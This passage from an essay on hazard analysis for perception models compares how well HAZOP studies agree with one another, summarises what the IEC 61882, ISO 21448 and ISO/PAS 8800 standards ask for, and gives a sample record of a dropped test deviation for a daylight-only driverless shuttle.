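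The Process Improvement Institute reports a more favourable figure, with two teams each missing only 5 per cent of the major accident scenarios that the other had found. It considers such differences small compared with the failure of more than 80 per cent of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited to deal properly with non-continuous operation, such as start-up and shutdown. This is a consultancy's account of its own audits, but computer vision has a very similar problem, since a dataset can cover most pairs of objects and still contain no tunnels.

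Defenders of the reduced analysis are right that no HAZOP covers every real-world hazard. Teams found between half and nine-tenths of what later turned out to matter, depending on the study and the measure. Nobody has measured a guideword analysis of a perception model in the same way, so it may not do equally well. Comparing the separate analyses behind CV-HAZOP would have been an ideal test of agreement, but the paper merges them without reporting how often they agreed. Six experts later searched the stereo datasets for hazards, but each took a different share of the list, so their agreement can't be measured either.

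Engineers at the plant also had an easy second chance to find hazards. They found the 20 extra ones during a week of checks and four days of commissioning, largely by walking round, looking and trying things out. Rare conditions on the road take far longer to appear.

Two teams could easily make the missing measurement by independently choosing parameters for the same pedestrian detector and counting how many they had in common. If they shared only a third, each team's choice of parameters would matter much more than how carefully it worked through its grid.

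### What the standards ask for

Under the 2016 edition of IEC 61882, the international standard for HAZOP, a study's results are comprehensive only if the properties and guidewords the team uses are comprehensive, so the analysis can be complete only relative to the team's model of the system.

ISO 21448:2022 deals with road vehicles that cause harm although nothing in them is broken, for instance because a detector can't pick out a pedestrian in glare. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. A finished worksheet is therefore not enough, although developers don't have to list the unknown scenarios, which would be impossible. According to Sahu and Carlan, the standard also requires datasets to approximate the real world well but gives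 no practical guidance on how to collect them.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 extends this approach to AI components in road vehicles and calls for developers to support their safety claims with a structured argument and evidence. A team could include a guideword analysis in that evidence, but would still have to argue that it had chosen the right parameters.

None of these documents forbids a team from dropping a deviation. Primatech's (2017) comparison of the two editions of IEC 61882 lists "retaining the risk by informed decision" as one of the accepted ways of treating a risk. A decision to drop a deviation can hardly count as informed unless someone recorded what the team knew at the time.

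### A record of one dropped deviation

Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, says analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. Two mistakes at the distillation unit show what a useful record of the uninvestigated types should contain.

The team had considered whether the product might freeze and block the condenser. It judged that this would not be serious, because the cooling water would normally be warmer than the product's freezing point and a bursting disc would relieve any pressure. In operation, the water was sometimes colder than expected, and blockages were more frequent than the team had assumed. No one had arranged to revisit the team's judgment if the water got colder, although it depended partly on the water temperature.

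The other mistake was more dangerous. Just before the plant started up, a check showed that a single electronic fault could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation kettle and release boiling methanol. The team had found the general problem months earlier but had not fully solved it, because the wording on the action sheet was ambiguous and some safety changes had already reduced the problem.

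The following record is for an imaginary driverless shuttle that operates only in daylight. Its engineers have decided not to test one combined deviation. Lux is a unit of illumination, and an ordinary overcast day provides well over 1,000 lux.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation | "Less" light (below 1,000 lux) together with "other than" an upright umbrella (tilted forward) |
| Possible effect | The detector misses a pedestrian whose head and body are hidden, and the shuttle doesn't brake |
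| Decision | Don't test the combination; keep testing tilted umbrellas in ordinary daylight |
| Reason | The last trip ends an hour before sunset, and the lowest reading on the route in April and May was 2,400 lux |
| What the reason depends on | Light stays above 1,000 lux whenever the shuttle is in service |
| Decided by | The perception engineer and the safety engineer, 4 June; the safety engineer is responsible for the entry |
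| Reopen if | The shuttle's light sensor reads below 1,000 lux in service; the route or timetable changes; engineers retrain the detector; anyone reports a missed pedestrian with an umbrella |
| How they will know | The shuttle sends the safety engineer a message after any reading below 1,000 lux; nobody can approve a new route, timetable or detector without checking this entry |

The reason for dropping the combination rests on two months of spring weather. Thick storm clouds can bring midday light below 1,000 lux, and people also tilt their umbrellas into the wind during storms. At three o'clock one July afternoon, the sensor reads 600 lux. The safety engineer gets the message, takes the shuttle out of service until the storm has passed, and puts the combination back on the list of tests.
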